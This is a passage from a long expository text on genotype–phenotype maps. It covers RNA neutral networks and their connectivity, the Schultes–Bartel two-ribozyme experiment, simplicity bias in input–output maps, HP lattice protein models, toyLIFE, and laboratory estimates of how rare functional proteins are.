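The mathematicians' version of the question ignores the chemistry at first and scatters the sequences with a given shape at random, like the baseline map of Greenbury and colleagues. The share λ of sequences that have the shape is then also the average share of neutral neighbours. With k letters and length n, the chance that none of a sequence's (k − 1)n neighbours has the shape is (1 − λ)^((k − 1)n). Since there are k^n sequences, the expected number with no neighbour in the set is

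k^n × (1 − λ)^((k − 1)n) = [k(1 − λ)^(k − 1)]^n

If the quantity in square brackets is less than 1, this number shrinks towards zero as the sequences get longer. If it is greater than 1, the number grows without limit. The change comes where the bracket equals exactly 1, which gives a threshold of

λ* = 1 − k^(−1/(k − 1))

In a random set of this kind, isolated members are the last obstacle to connection, so above the threshold the set almost certainly forms a single network. The same count applies to sequences outside the set, so above the threshold nearly every sequence in the space is next to a member. This count gives a threshold of 0.37 for a four-letter alphabet and 0.5 for a two-letter one.

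Christian Reidys, Stadler and Schuster published the full theory in 1997. Forst, Reidys and Weber had earlier described, in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Optimization*, how to adapt it to RNA, where a single mutation in a paired region usually breaks the pair. They consider only sequences compatible with a given shape, and count two kinds of step. One changes a single unpaired base, and the other replaces a whole pair with another pair. Unpaired positions have an alphabet of four letters, which gives a threshold of 0.37. Paired positions have six possible pairs, which gives a threshold of 0.30. The model predicts a connected network when the neutral share of each kind of step exceeds its threshold.

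Measured shares of neutral neighbours fall both above and below these values. Jörg and colleagues examined 82 natural RNAs of 30 to 50 bases and found robustness between 0.23 and 0.52, counting only single mutations. Aguirre and colleagues enumerated all sequences of length 12 and found that a folded sequence has on average 16.74 neutral neighbours out of 36, or 0.46. The neutral sets for 55 of the 57 shapes are split, into as many as 42 pieces, although the random model predicts that nearly all of the sets would be connected when the average share is this far above 0.37.

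Neutral sets split mainly because some pair swaps need two mutations. G·C, G·U and A·U can change into one another one mutation at a time, and so can C·G, U·G and U·A, but no single mutation leads from one group to the other without breaking the pair. Each pair in a shape therefore stays in its group as long as the sequence changes one letter at a time and keeps its shape. Greenbury and colleagues explain that a stem of n pairs therefore splits its neutral set into about 2^n parts. The table gives four of the shapes that Aguirre and colleagues enumerated.

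| Shape | Pairs (n) | Compatible sequences | Sequences with the shape | Bits | 2^n | Separate pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(....)......` | 1 | 6,291,456 | 31,848 | 9.0 | 2 | 3 |
| `((....))....` | 2 | 2,359,296 | 152,393 | 6.8 | 4 | 9 |
| `(((....)))..` | 3 | 884,736 | 218,567 | 6.3 | 8 | 16 |
| `((((....))))` | 4 | 331,776 | 117,253 | 7.2 | 16 | 21 |

Every set in the table has more pieces than the pair groups alone would produce, so some groups split further. The third and fourth columns show two opposing effects of adding pairs. Each additional pair rules out more sequences, but a larger share of the remaining sequences fold into the shape because the pair makes it more stable. Of the 57 shapes, the one with three pairs has the most sequences.

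The random model can also underestimate connectivity, because it leaves out the clustering of sequences with the same shape. In real maps, a shape's robustness falls only slowly as the fraction of sequences that fold into it gets smaller, very roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that fraction. Shapes far below the random model's threshold for forming networks can therefore have large ones in RNA. Because the chemistry of pairing also divides sets above the threshold, the threshold is a poor guide in both directions.

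Some of the disagreement over whether RNA networks are connected comes from different definitions of a step. Schuster and Fontana describe networks whose members are one "or at most two" mutations apart, which lets one base pair replace another in a single step. Jörg and colleagues define a network by single mutations, yet state that neutral sets in RNA are almost always connected. The complete enumeration at length 12 contradicts this. The barrier between the two groups of pairs does not depend on length, so it should exist in longer molecules too.

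Even when a shape's set of sequences splits into many parts, each part may still be enormous. If the shape has 15 pairs and its set splits evenly into 2^15 parts, specifying one part takes only 15 more bits than specifying the whole set. A single part can also extend across sequence space. Because G·C and A·U belong to the same group and differ in both letters, two sequences in one part can differ at every position. A population confined to one part can therefore change its whole sequence, but it can't reach every sequence that has the shape.

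### A set of 10^22 sequences

To measure neutral sets too small for random sampling to find, Jörg and colleagues calculated the tiny fraction of sequences in such a set as a product of larger fractions. They defined a series of nested sets. The innermost contains the sequences that fold exactly into the target shape, the next contains those whose shape is within one step of the target, and so on out to the whole space, where a step is the opening or closing of one base pair. They used a random walk inside each set to estimate what share of it belongs to the next set in, then multiplied these shares to get the size of the innermost set. The walks also exchange sequences with one another, which keeps the estimate accurate when a set is in several pieces.

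One of the molecules they measured is a small nuclear RNA of 50 bases from *Pyrococcus abyssi*, a deep-sea microbe. About 1.1 × 10^22 sequences fold into its predicted shape, out of 4^50 (1.3 × 10^30) sequences of that length, so the fraction is about 8.7 × 10^−9. (The paper gives 1.1 × 10^−9, which does not match its own count.) Specifying one particular sequence of 50 bases takes 100 bits, but because any of the 1.1 × 10^22 sequences will do, the target is about 73 bits smaller, or roughly 27 bits.

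The set therefore contains a vast number of sequences but is a tiny share of the total, and which of these matters depends on how many sequences can be tried. Sumedha and colleagues put the practical limit for a test-tube experiment at about 10^15 molecules. If these were random sequences of 50 bases, nearly nine million of them would have the *Pyrococcus* shape, whereas the chance of including one particular sequence would be about 1 in 10^15. An average shape at length 100, at up to 79 bits, could be too rare for the same experiment to find.

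These figures are for secondary structure alone, and many molecules need more than the right shape to work. Jörg and colleagues mention the hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA that cuts itself, in which some mutations leave the secondary structure intact but stop the cutting. Fewer sequences work than fold into the right shape, and the computer model doesn't show how many fewer.

### Robustness and the supply of new shapes

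Wagner's general thesis is that robustness and innovation conflict for a single sequence but not for a whole neutral network. If most mutations to a sequence leave the molecule's shape unchanged, few of them can produce a new one. But a population can spread along the network while keeping the old shape, and different parts of the network border on different new shapes. A shape with a larger network therefore gives access to more new shapes, even though each of its sequences is somewhat harder to change.

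Sumedha and colleagues tested this by starting from a sequence and walking at random along its neutral network. At each stage they compared the shapes one mutation away with those around the starting sequence. After a moderate number of changes, more than 80% of the nearby shapes were new. They also sampled a million shape-changing mutations around the network of a 54-base hammerhead motif and found 259,689 different shapes, with the number still rising in proportion to the sample size. The new shapes were often very different from the original. In the two natural molecules they studied, a typical shape-changing mutation affected between 7 and 12 base pairs.

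The measurements by Jörg and colleagues suggest that the trade-off favours large networks. Across their 82 molecules, neutral set size varies by 14 orders of magnitude, while robustness only rises from 0.23 to 0.52. The share of neighbours with a different shape therefore falls from 77% to 48%, which is a small loss per sequence compared with the gain in the number of sequences.

Greenbury and colleagues found, however, that neighbours on a network tend to border on the same new shapes, which slows the discovery of others. Very robust sequences have few new shapes around them, and those few resemble the old one. Fontana describes simulations in which selection for a stable fold drives a population into a region of such sequences, where it can keep drifting between sequences without finding much that is new. So high robustness can help a population keep its current shape while making further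 change harder.

Networks also make a shape easier to keep when copying is inaccurate. Suppose that molecules with a useful shape multiply σ times as fast as the others, and that Q is the chance of copying a sequence without error. If only one sequence worked, selection could maintain it only while Q stayed above 1/σ. Schuster and Fontana add the copies that contain errors but still have the shape. If these are a share λ of all faulty copies, the condition becomes

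Q + λ(1 − Q) > 1/σ

If σ = 2 and λ = 0.3, a population can keep the shape when only 29% of copies are perfect, compared with 50% if λ were zero. The formula implies that if λ is greater than 1/σ, no error rate can eliminate the shape. That conclusion is doubtful, because the formula gives a copy with many errors the same chance of keeping the shape as a copy with one error. At very high error rates, a copy is close to a random sequence, and its chance of having the shape falls towards f.

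### Two ribozymes that meet

All of these results come from computed shapes. The best-known laboratory test is *One Sequence, Two Ribozymes* (2000), in which Erik Schultes and David Bartel asked whether real molecules could keep working while their sequences changed almost completely. They chose two ribozymes (RNAs that act as enzymes) that share no apparent structural features. One is a ligase, evolved in a test tube, and joins itself to another strand of RNA. The other comes from the hepatitis delta virus and cuts itself. *Mapping the Conformational Landscape of the Neutral Network of RNA Sequences* gives their lengths as 87 and 86 bases.

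Some sequence is compatible with both folds, as is true for any two secondary structures of the same length. If we draw a line between every two positions that pair in either fold, each position has at most two lines, one from each fold, so the lines form chains and closed rings. Lines from the two folds alternate around a ring, so each ring has an even number of positions. Writing G and C alternately along every chain and ring therefore satisfies all the pairs in both folds. The bases of such a sequence could pair in either way, but a real molecule might not take up either fold, let alone work as an enzyme in both.

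Schultes and Bartel designed a meeting sequence by hand. According to *Many Activities, One Structure*, it lay 42 mutations from the ligase and 44 from the viral ribozyme. The molecule they made performed both reactions, though at a very low level. Fontana adds that a few mutations in either direction produced sequences specialised for one reaction and about as active as the original ribozymes. From each of these, Schultes and Bartel found a path of about 40 steps back to the corresponding original ribozyme, along which activity stayed about the same.

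The experiment confirms the models' predictions that a ribozyme can change about half of its bases along a path without losing its function, and that the networks of two unrelated folds can come within a few mutations of each other. It is much weaker evidence about how often networks come this close. Schultes and Bartel used their knowledge of both structures to find the route, whereas a population would have to find it by mutation and selection. The crossing between the networks was also not neutral, because activity dropped sharply there.

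Manrubia and colleagues consider the existence of neutral networks firmly established by experiment, though Rotrattanadumrong and Yokobayashi (2022) noted in *Experimental exploration of a ribozyme neutral network* that recent experiments had provided little evidence of large ones. They used an evolutionary algorithm guided by deep learning to search for sequences that kept a ligase ribozyme's activity. They then took two active ribozymes that differed at 16 positions, measured all 2^16 = 65,536 combinations of the differences, and found many neutral paths between the two. Because they tested every intermediate, this is stronger evidence of connection than one designed path, but it covers only a small region between two sequences that already worked.

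Other paths are neutral only in a loose sense. *Evolution of the substrate specificity of an RNA ligase ribozyme* describes a path between two ligases that use different chemical forms of their substrate. The intermediates are active, but less so than the ligases at either end, which would make the crossing difficult for organisms with low mutation rates. The two ligases belong to one neutral network if the phenotype is defined as having some ligase activity. This path does not connect them if the phenotype requires as much activity as the ends have, although better intermediates may exist elsewhere.

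## The view that maps favour simple outcomes

Schuster and colleagues concentrated on RNA's common shapes. The Oxford physicist Ard Louis, Kamaludin Dingle and their colleagues have studied why some shapes have far more genotypes than others. In their view, most genotypes in a genotype–phenotype map produce a few phenotypes, which tend to be simple. If so, a complex phenotype can have an enormous number of genotypes and still be rare.

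This unequal division is known as phenotype bias. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* (Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2021) reports that for RNA of length 20, the most common shape has about 10 orders of magnitude more sequences than the rarest. At length 100, the estimated gap is over 50 orders of magnitude. Narrowing the space to the rarest shape therefore takes about 33 more halvings than narrowing it to the most common one at length 20, and more than 166 more at length 100. For comparison, narrowing the space to a single sequence of length 100 takes 200 halvings, or 200 bits.

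Versatility, the average number of letters that a position accepts, explains much of this. In *Statistical theory of phenotype abundance distributions*, García-Martín, Catalán and colleagues estimate that in long RNAs an unpaired position accepts 2.79 letters on average and a paired one only 1.17. The size of a neutral set is roughly the product of its versatilities, so turning two unpaired positions into a pair divides its size by about 5.7, and adding ten pairs this way divides it by about 35 million. At length 16, only 648 of the 5,223 possible shapes have any sequences.

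### A bound on the share of a complex outcome

Which phenotypes get the large shares is a separate matter, and here Louis and Dingle draw on the theory of Kolmogorov complexity. The 2^−K rule for computers fed random bits does not apply directly to RNA folding, which can't run arbitrary programs. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker relation for ordinary maps:

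P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

Here x is an output, such as an RNA shape, and P(x) is the chance that a random input produces it, which equals its fraction f. K(x) is an estimate of the output's complexity. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the output. The output x is therefore a target of at least aK(x) + b bits. The largest possible P(x) falls exponentially as K(x) rises, and this is called simplicity bias.

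The bound can be derived from a program that runs the map on every input and lists each output x with its share P(x) of the inputs. A standard code can then give each output a code word of about 1 − log2 P(x) bits, so an output with a thousandth of the inputs needs about 11 bits. Any output with a large share has a short description for someone who already has the map, which means an output with no short description can't have a large share.

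The relation is only an upper bound because, in an ordinary map, a simple output may have very few inputs, or none. On a general-purpose computer, by contrast, a short description of an output is itself a program, so random input bits will sometimes produce that output.

Dingle and colleagues give five conditions for the bound:

- The map must be simple, meaning that its rules take far fewer bits to describe than a typical output does.
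- It must have many more inputs than outputs.
- It must have a large number of outputs.
- It must be nonlinear, because a linear map cannot favour any output.
- It must be well behaved, which rules out maps that often produce outputs like the digits of π, which look random but have a short description.

RNA folding meets the first condition because the pairing rules stay the same however long the molecule is. In the second map from the discussion of description length, half of all genotypes produce one patternless string. That map fails the condition because its definition includes the string.

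The last condition is needed because nobody can compute true Kolmogorov complexity in general. Dingle and colleagues estimate it by compression. They write the output as a binary string and break it into successive pieces, each just long enough to be new. A regular string breaks into fewer, longer pieces than an irregular one because most of it repeats what came before. K is the number of pieces, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times log2 of the string's length. The bound in this practical form is a conjecture. Its constants a and b stand in for unknown constants in the underlying theorem, which are negligible only for very complex outputs.

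For RNA of 55 bases, Dingle and colleagues estimated a = 0.32 and b = 3.2. They write a dot as 00, an opening bracket as 10 and a closing bracket as 01, so each shape becomes a string of 110 digits. A single hairpin with 20 pairs and a loop of 15 bases gives a string that alternates, then has a run of zeros, then alternates again. The string breaks into five pieces whether it is read forwards or backwards, so K is 5 × log2 110, or about 34, and the bound is 0.32 × 34 + 3.2, or about 14 bits. The same calculation gives the following bounds for shapes with more pieces.

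| Pieces | K | Bits, at least | Share of sequences, at most | Number of sequences, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34 | 14 | 1 in 17,000 | 8 × 10^28 |
| 10 | 68 | 25 | 1 in 31 million | 4 × 10^25 |
| 15 | 102 | 36 | 1 in 58 billion | 2 × 10^22 |
| 20 | 136 | 47 | 1 in 10^14 | 10^19 |

A shape of 15 pieces could have as many as 2 × 10^22 sequences, and a blind search would still need at least 58 billion draws on average to find one. The most complex shapes at this length have about 20 pieces. RNA of 55 bases has about 10^13 shapes, so the average shape has about one in 10^13 of the sequences, and the upper bound for a shape of 20 pieces is close to that share. The bound therefore shows little more than that the most complex shapes are not more common than average, and many of them are much rarer.

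The hairpin shows how far below the bound a simple output can fall. Each pair has a 6 in 16 chance of getting suitable bases, so a random sequence has suitable bases for all 20 pairs with probability (6/16)^20, about 1 in 330 million. A long perfect stem is therefore unlikely to arise by chance even though its description is short, and the hairpin is a target of at least 28 bits, twice the 14-bit minimum set by the bound.

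Outputs far below the bound are common in a list of all possible outputs, but random inputs seldom produce them. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) explains that the further an output falls below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it. Such an input can be described by giving the output and the input's position in the list of inputs that produce it. This description is short if the output is simple and the list is short. Most inputs have no short description, so a random input is unlikely to be one of these. The bound therefore estimates an output's probability well if a random input produced the output, but poorly if someone picked it from the list of possible outputs. Random inputs need not usually yield simple outputs, because complex outputs may be so numerous that their combined probability is greater.

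### Proteins, cell cycles and stripes

In their 2018 paper, Dingle and colleagues also tested the bound on a model of a cell's daily clock, in which 15 parameters can each take eight values. They recorded whether the concentration of one product was rising or falling at each of 50 moments, which gave a string of 50 digits. About 2% of the strings accounted for half of all settings, and most of the strings that random settings produced had probabilities within one or two orders of magnitude of the bound. The relation therefore seems to hold for parameters as well as for sequences.

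*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) looks for the same pattern in nature. Many proteins work in groups, joined at matching patches on their surfaces. The paper measures a group's complexity by the smallest number of different patches needed to assemble it. Among natural groups of six proteins, the common arrangements need few kinds of patch and are highly symmetrical, far more so than the full set of possible arrangements.

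A survey of existing proteins can't show whether selection favoured symmetry for its own sake, so Johnston and colleagues simulated evolution in a model where square tiles stick together at their edges according to a binary genome. They gave every shape made of 16 tiles the highest fitness. Of the 13,079,255 such shapes, only 17 belong to the two most symmetrical classes, yet those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the population. Selection explains why the shapes had 16 tiles but not their symmetry, because an irregular shape of 16 tiles was just as fit. Symmetrical shapes reuse the same few instructions, which leaves more of the genome free to vary.

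In the same paper, Johnston and colleagues tested a model of the yeast cell cycle with 156 parameters. They sampled five million settings and again found that complex time curves were exponentially rarer than simple ones. The natural curve was both the simplest and the most common. This last result is less striking than it seems, because they sampled each parameter only between a quarter and twice its natural value, around settings already known to produce that curve.

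Weaker support comes from small gene circuits. Arboleda-Rivera, Machado-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating multi-input processing 3-node gene regulatory network topologies*, searched for three-gene circuits that switch a gene on in a stripe across the middle of a row of 30 cells. They found 2,061 circuits with 714 different wiring patterns. More complex wiring patterns tended to be less abundant, with a rank correlation of −0.32, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking and 0 no relation. But every circuit makes the same stripe, so this correlation concerns the complexity of the mechanism, not the outcome. The search was also guided by fitness, so a wiring pattern's abundance reflects how often the search arrived at it, which may differ from its share of parameter space.

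*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) extends the finding to biomorphs, computer-drawn figures that Richard Dawkins devised as a simplified model of how bodies develop. Evidence from real development is much harder to get, because nobody can list the other forms that an animal's genes might have produced.

### The arrival of the frequent

Unlike a random sample of genotypes, an evolving population is subject to selection. Manrubia and colleagues describe a traditional argument that phenotype bias should therefore matter little, because a fitter type outgrows its rivals exponentially and this will swamp even large differences in how often types arise. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, answered that selection can only favour a phenotype once a mutation has produced it.

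They calculated how long a population takes to find a new phenotype p while it drifts on the neutral network of an old one, q. If ρ is the robustness of q, then a share 1 − ρ of mutations leave q, and to a first approximation a fraction f of those produce p. The chance that a given mutation produces p is therefore about (1 − ρ)f. If the population produces M mutations in each generation, it has an even chance of having found p after roughly

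T = 0.69 / (M(1 − ρ)f)

generations. Suppose M is 1,000 and ρ is 1/2. A phenotype with a fraction of 10^−6 then takes about 1,400 generations to appear, and one with a fraction of 10^−16 takes about 14 trillion. By the time the second appears, the environment may have changed many times, or the population may have settled on something else.

Simulations with RNA confirmed that discovery times vary over many orders of magnitude and that frequent shapes tend to come first. But a shape's global fraction only roughly predicts when it is found. RNA populations found new shapes more slowly than the simplest theory predicts, because neighbouring sequences border on similar shapes, and some common shapes did not border on the starting network. Schaper and Louis simulated a population with two better shapes within reach, one frequent and one rare. The frequent shape usually took over, even when the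 rare one was much fitter, an effect they call the "arrival of the frequent".

It differs from the advantage that a large network has once both phenotypes are present. Catalán, García-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Entropic contribution to phenotype fitness*, worked out when a population will move from a phenotype α to a phenotype β. If μ is the small chance that a copy carries a mutation, β wins when its replication rate exceeds that of α by a factor of more than about

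1 + μ(γα − γβ) / ((k − 1)L)

Here γ measures how well connected a network is, and roughly equals the number of neutral neighbours that a typical member has. It can't exceed (k − 1)L, the total number of neighbours, so the factor is never much more than 1 + μ. If 1% of copies carry a mutation, a phenotype that replicates just over 1% faster will win, however small its network. At low mutation rates, then, a large network mainly helps a phenotype to be found first, and does little to protect it from a fitter rival that has already arrived.

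Connection matters more when mutations are frequent. Catalán and colleagues cite an experiment with viroids, small RNAs that infect plants. The researchers who ran it concluded that a lineage can raise its fitness by reducing the harm from mutations, as well as by replicating faster.

Schaper and Louis infer that the fittest phenotypes may never arise. Catalán and colleagues agree that evolution very probably misses the fittest phenotype, but calculate that the loss of fitness is largely inconsequential because evolution can reach others that are nearly as fit. This result is reassuring if any good phenotype will do, but not if an outcome specified in advance is required.

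### Natural RNA against random samples

If arrival dominates, natural RNAs should look much like random ones. To test this, Dingle and colleagues took natural RNAs of six lengths between 40 and 126 bases from RNAcentral, a public database of RNAs that do not code for proteins. Few exact shapes appear more than once in the database, so they grouped the shapes by broad features. The coarsest grouping ignores the lengths of stems and loops and keeps only the arrangement of the stems. They folded one to five million random sequences of each length and compared how often each broad shape appeared among the random and natural RNAs.

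The natural RNAs had 225 broad shapes across the six lengths, and the random samples contained 224 of them. At length 126, the natural RNAs had 68 of about 10^12 possible broad shapes, and a million random sequences were enough to produce all 68. The natural and random frequencies were also closely correlated, at between 0.86 and 0.95 on a logarithmic scale. Dingle and colleagues conclude that selection mostly refines the sequence once a good enough shape has arisen, and seldom replaces that shape with a better one.

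Some of this agreement depends on how coarsely the phenotype is defined. At length 55, about 10^4 random sequences were enough to find every natural shape under the coarsest of five groupings, but the finest required about 10^7. Johnston and colleagues compared exact shapes at length 30 and still found a substantial correlation of 0.71. Another concern is that the same program folded both the natural and the random sequences, so any errors it makes would affect both sets. But Dingle and colleagues found similar results with a second database, in which shapes are inferred by comparing related sequences instead of folding them.

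The clearest exception is the shape that includes the cloverleaf of transfer RNA, the molecule that carries amino acids to where cells build proteins. This shape is far more frequent in the database than in random samples. Dingle and colleagues attribute this to researchers' special interest in transfer RNA. That may be right, but all cells depend on the molecule, and selection for its function could have the same effect. The match with random samples is an average over many molecules with different histories, so there could still have been strong selection in particular cases.

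It also does not show that functional RNAs are as common as RNAs with the right broad shape. Dingle and colleagues suggest that random sequences could easily have supplied the basic structures early life needed, which answers part of Salisbury's puzzle.

### Complexity relative to a map

A map can be strongly biased without favouring simple outputs. In 2018, Dingle and colleagues built one that turns 32 binary digits into 32 others. It multiplies the input by a square table of numbers, each randomly set to 1 or −1, and writes a 0 for every negative result and a 1 for the rest. More than half of the inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but the number of inputs that led to an output was unrelated to its complexity. The table's 1,024 independently chosen entries hold far more information than any output, and they determine which outputs are common.

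They then made the table simpler by choosing only its first row and producing each later row by shifting the one above it one place. Simplicity bias appeared when the first row was very simple and disappeared as that row became more complex. An output can therefore be rare under one table and common under another, although its description has not changed.

Strictly, the complexity in the bound is the length of an output's description for someone who already has the map. This is nearly the same as the ordinary length if the map is simple, because the map then contributes almost nothing, but it can be much shorter if the map is complicated. The choice of measure also depends on the system. Johnston and colleagues count a ring of six identical proteins and a ring of ten as equally complex because the same two matching patches can build either, even though a drawing of the larger ring contains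 more parts.

The bound supports the second premise of the small-target argument, that a long description implies a small share of the possibilities. This support extends well beyond general-purpose computers, but only to maps that contain little information about the outcome. If a system's rules, or the data that shape them, already contain much of that information, an outcome that is complicated in itself may still take up a large share of the settings.

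How widely the bound applies is still an open question. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that researchers have yet to determine which systems will show simplicity bias. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (October 2025) lists reported examples ranging from RNA and protein structures to financial time series and deep neural networks. Real molecules can switch between several shapes, so one genotype can produce several phenotypes. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* (May 2026) reports phenotype bias in models of RNA, protein folding and self-assembling tiles that allow for this.

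The 2025 paper also accounts for the starting phenotype. It sets an upper bound on the chance of moving from one phenotype to another using conditional complexity, the length of the shortest description of the new phenotype given the old one. A complex phenotype has a long description from scratch but may need only a short one given a similar phenotype, so the bound allows it to be a likely next step for a lineage that starts there.

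## How rare working proteins are, and whether they are connected

The evidence for large connected networks and for simplicity bias comes mainly from RNA. Proteins do most of the chemical work in cells, and estimates of the fraction of protein sequences that work range from about 1 in 10^11 to 1 in 10^77. Much of this gap comes from different definitions of a working protein. Simplified models show how much the definition matters, because a computer can fold every sequence in them.

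### Beads on a lattice

Amino acids differ in many ways, but the most important difference for folding is how strongly they avoid water. Hydrophobic amino acids tend to gather in the protein's core, while polar ones can stay at the surface. The HP model keeps only this distinction. It represents a protein as a string of beads, each hydrophobic (H) or polar (P), on a grid where no two beads share a point. Two beads are in contact if they occupy adjacent points but are not next to each other on the string, and the energy of a contact depends on the types of the two beads. The phenotype is the shape with the lowest total energy. If two or more shapes tie for the lowest, the sequence counts as not folding. Machine-learning programs can now predict real protein structures accurately, but *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* notes that they do less to explain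 the map from sequences to structures.

Li, Helling and colleagues (1996), in *Why Do Proteins Look Like Proteins?*, studied strings of 27 beads, each H (hydrophobic) or P (polar), that fill a cube three beads wide. A contact between two H beads lowers the energy by 2.3 units, a contact between H and P lowers it by 1, and a contact between two P beads leaves it unchanged. The string can fill the cube in 51,704 ways, and they found which of these shapes have the lowest energy for each of the 2^27 sequences. Only 4.75% of the sequences have a unique lowest-energy shape.

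A shape's designability is the number of sequences that fold into it. The average is about 62, but 4,256 shapes have none and the most designable shape has 3,794. If the shapes were statistically alike, the chance of finding even one with more than 120 sequences would be about 2 in a million. The table gives the size of four targets in this model.

| Phenotype | Number of sequences | Bits |
|---|---|---|
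| Any unique shape | 6.4 million | 4.4 |
| The most designable shape | 3,794 | 15 |
| A shape of average designability | 62 | 21 |
| One particular sequence | 1 | 27 |

The ten most designable shapes are unusually regular. Each has eight or nine straight runs of three beads, compared with an average of 5.4. This fits the view that maps favour simple outcomes, although Li and colleagues did not measure the length of a shape's description. They also found that two sequences can fold into the same shape even if they differ at more than half of their positions.

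Tang (1999), in *Simple Models of the Protein Folding Problem*, reports that the same shapes tend to be highly designable when the model uses all 20 amino acids found in real proteins instead of two. With 20, exact ties in energy are rare, so 96.7% of sequences have a unique lowest-energy shape. But many of these sequences have a second shape with nearly the same energy, and heat could make the protein switch between the two. If the lowest-energy shape has to be below all others by 0.4 times the typical thermal energy, only about 30% of sequences qualify, and at 0.8 times, about 8% do. A stricter definition of folding can therefore make folding proteins about 12 times rarer.

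Tang also explains why designability varies so much. If only burial matters, one can write each shape as a string with 1 for a core position and 0 for a surface position, and each sequence as a string with 1 for H and 0 for P. Apart from a constant, the energy is the number of places where the two strings differ, so a sequence folds into the shape with the nearest string. When few other shapes have similar strings, a shape is the nearest one for a wider range of sequences, so more sequences fold into it. Some shapes share a string with another shape, so no sequence can fold uniquely into either of them.

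In this version of the model, all the sequences that fold into a given shape form a single network. Suppose a sequence differs from the string for shape A in three places and from every other shape's string in at least four. Correcting one of the three mismatches reduces the distance to A to two and can't reduce any other distance below three, so the new sequence still folds into A. Repeating the step leads to the sequence that matches A exactly. Every sequence that folds into A has a path of this kind to the exact match, so they are all connected.

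### Small networks in other versions

A connected network is not necessarily large. Greenbury and colleagues examined two other versions of the HP model, in which only contacts between H beads lower the energy. When strings of 24 beads can take any shape, 98% of sequences do not fold, and the rest are divided among 61,086 shapes, with an average of about five sequences per shape. When strings of 25 beads must fill a 5 × 5 square, 82% do not fold, but there are only 549 shapes, so each has about 11,000 sequences on average. The strings are almost the same length, so this roughly 2,000-fold difference comes mainly from the shapes that the model allows.

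*A comparison of genotype-phenotype maps for RNA and proteins* (2012) similarly reports that, among short sequences with reduced alphabets, many fewer proteins fold than RNA molecules, but the proteins fold into many more structures.

A small set of sequences can't be very robust, however well its members connect. In a two-letter alphabet, the members of a set of n sequences have on average at most log2 n neighbours in the set. For five sequences of length 24, the limit is 2.3 neutral neighbours out of 24, a robustness below 0.1. For 3,794 sequences of length 27, it is 11.9 out of 27, or 0.44. *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve* reports that many networks in the HP model are exactly as robust as their size allows, though this is more common among small networks.

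Manrubia and colleagues describe versions of the HP model in which neutral networks are very small and mostly disconnected, so that evolving a new shape is difficult or impossible. Greenbury and colleagues found that neutral sets in the HP model have fewer separate pieces than those in RNA, probably because no pairing rule divides them. These findings can both be true, because a set of five sequences has at most five pieces even if no two are connected. A network can also be connected internally but have few links to the networks of other shapes. *Evolutionary Dynamics on Protein Bi-stability Landscapes can Potentially Resolve Adaptive Conflicts* describes the networks of the HP model as islands, one for each structure, which single mutations or recombination can bridge.

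### Adding regulation and metabolism

Cells depend on what proteins do together, and a change to one protein may not affect their combined behavior. To study this, Arias, Catalán and colleagues (2014) built a simplified cell in *toyLIFE*. Each of its genes has 20 binary letters. The first four form a promoter, which controls when the gene is active, and the other 16 specify a protein that folds on a 4 × 4 grid. Proteins can form pairs, attach to promoters or food molecules, and switch genes on or off. A pair of proteins breaks the molecule it holds when another protein binds to one member of the pair more strongly.

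toyLIFE has 2,710 different proteins, and any single mutation to a protein's sequence either stops it from folding or produces a different protein. In *Adding levels of complexity enhances robustness and evolvability*, Catalán, Wagner and colleagues (2018) asked whether the whole cell is as sensitive to mutation as its proteins are. They defined the phenotype as the set of food molecules that a genotype can break down, and worked out the phenotypes of all genotypes with two or three genes.

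With two genes, only about 0.2% of genotypes can break down any food molecule. These 1.1 billion genotypes produce 775 phenotypes, and most of the neutral sets are highly fragmented. According to a formula that Catalán and colleagues fitted to their data, a phenotype with the average number of genotypes, 1.4 million, has about 5,000 separate networks. Adding genes raises average robustness from about 0.20 with two genes to 0.43 with three and 0.62 with five. A neutral walk that always moves away from its starting point can change 28% of the letters with two genes, just over half with three and about 70% with five.

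Catalán and colleagues suggest that adding levels of organisation makes a phenotype more robust, and their results partly support this. In genotypes with three genes, 54% of mutations to the first letter of a promoter changed how the genes were regulated without changing which food molecules the cell could break down. But most of the improvement from adding genes comes from genes that do nothing. About 18 of the 20 letters in each additional gene can change without any effect, and 99.6% of the working genotypes with three genes have phenotypes that two genes can produce.

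A spare gene improves connection much more than it improves the odds of a blind search. On average, each of the 775 original phenotypes is a target of about 18.6 bits with two genes and 17.2 bits with three. This small gain arises mainly because any of the three genes can be the spare one. Connection in toyLIFE depends heavily on how much unused material the genotype contains, while the fraction of genotypes that produce a given phenotype depends on what the working genes must do.

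### Laboratory estimates

For real proteins, biologists have used two methods to estimate the share of sequences that work. One is to make a very large collection of random proteins and look for any that do a chosen job. The other is to start from a protein that works, measure how much change it tolerates, and extrapolate to the whole sequence.

In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, Keefe and Szostak (2001) searched 6 × 10^12 proteins, each with 80 random amino acids in a row, for ones that bind ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for many reactions in cells. They attached each protein to the RNA that encodes it so that they could copy and identify the successful ones. They found four new ATP-binding proteins, which seemed unrelated to one another and to any known biological protein. Allowing for losses during selection, they estimated that about 1 in 10^11 random proteins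 binds ATP, similar to the share in comparable collections of RNA. The share that can bind ATP unaided may be smaller, because the attached RNA seems to have helped proteins from the early rounds of selection bind.

Binding to another protein seems to be about as rare. In *The use of mRNA display to select high-affinity protein-binding peptides*, Wilson, Keefe and Szostak (2001) searched about 10^13 random peptides, or short proteins, and found 20 different ones that bind the protein streptavidin. That is about 1 in 5 × 10^11, a target of 39 bits.

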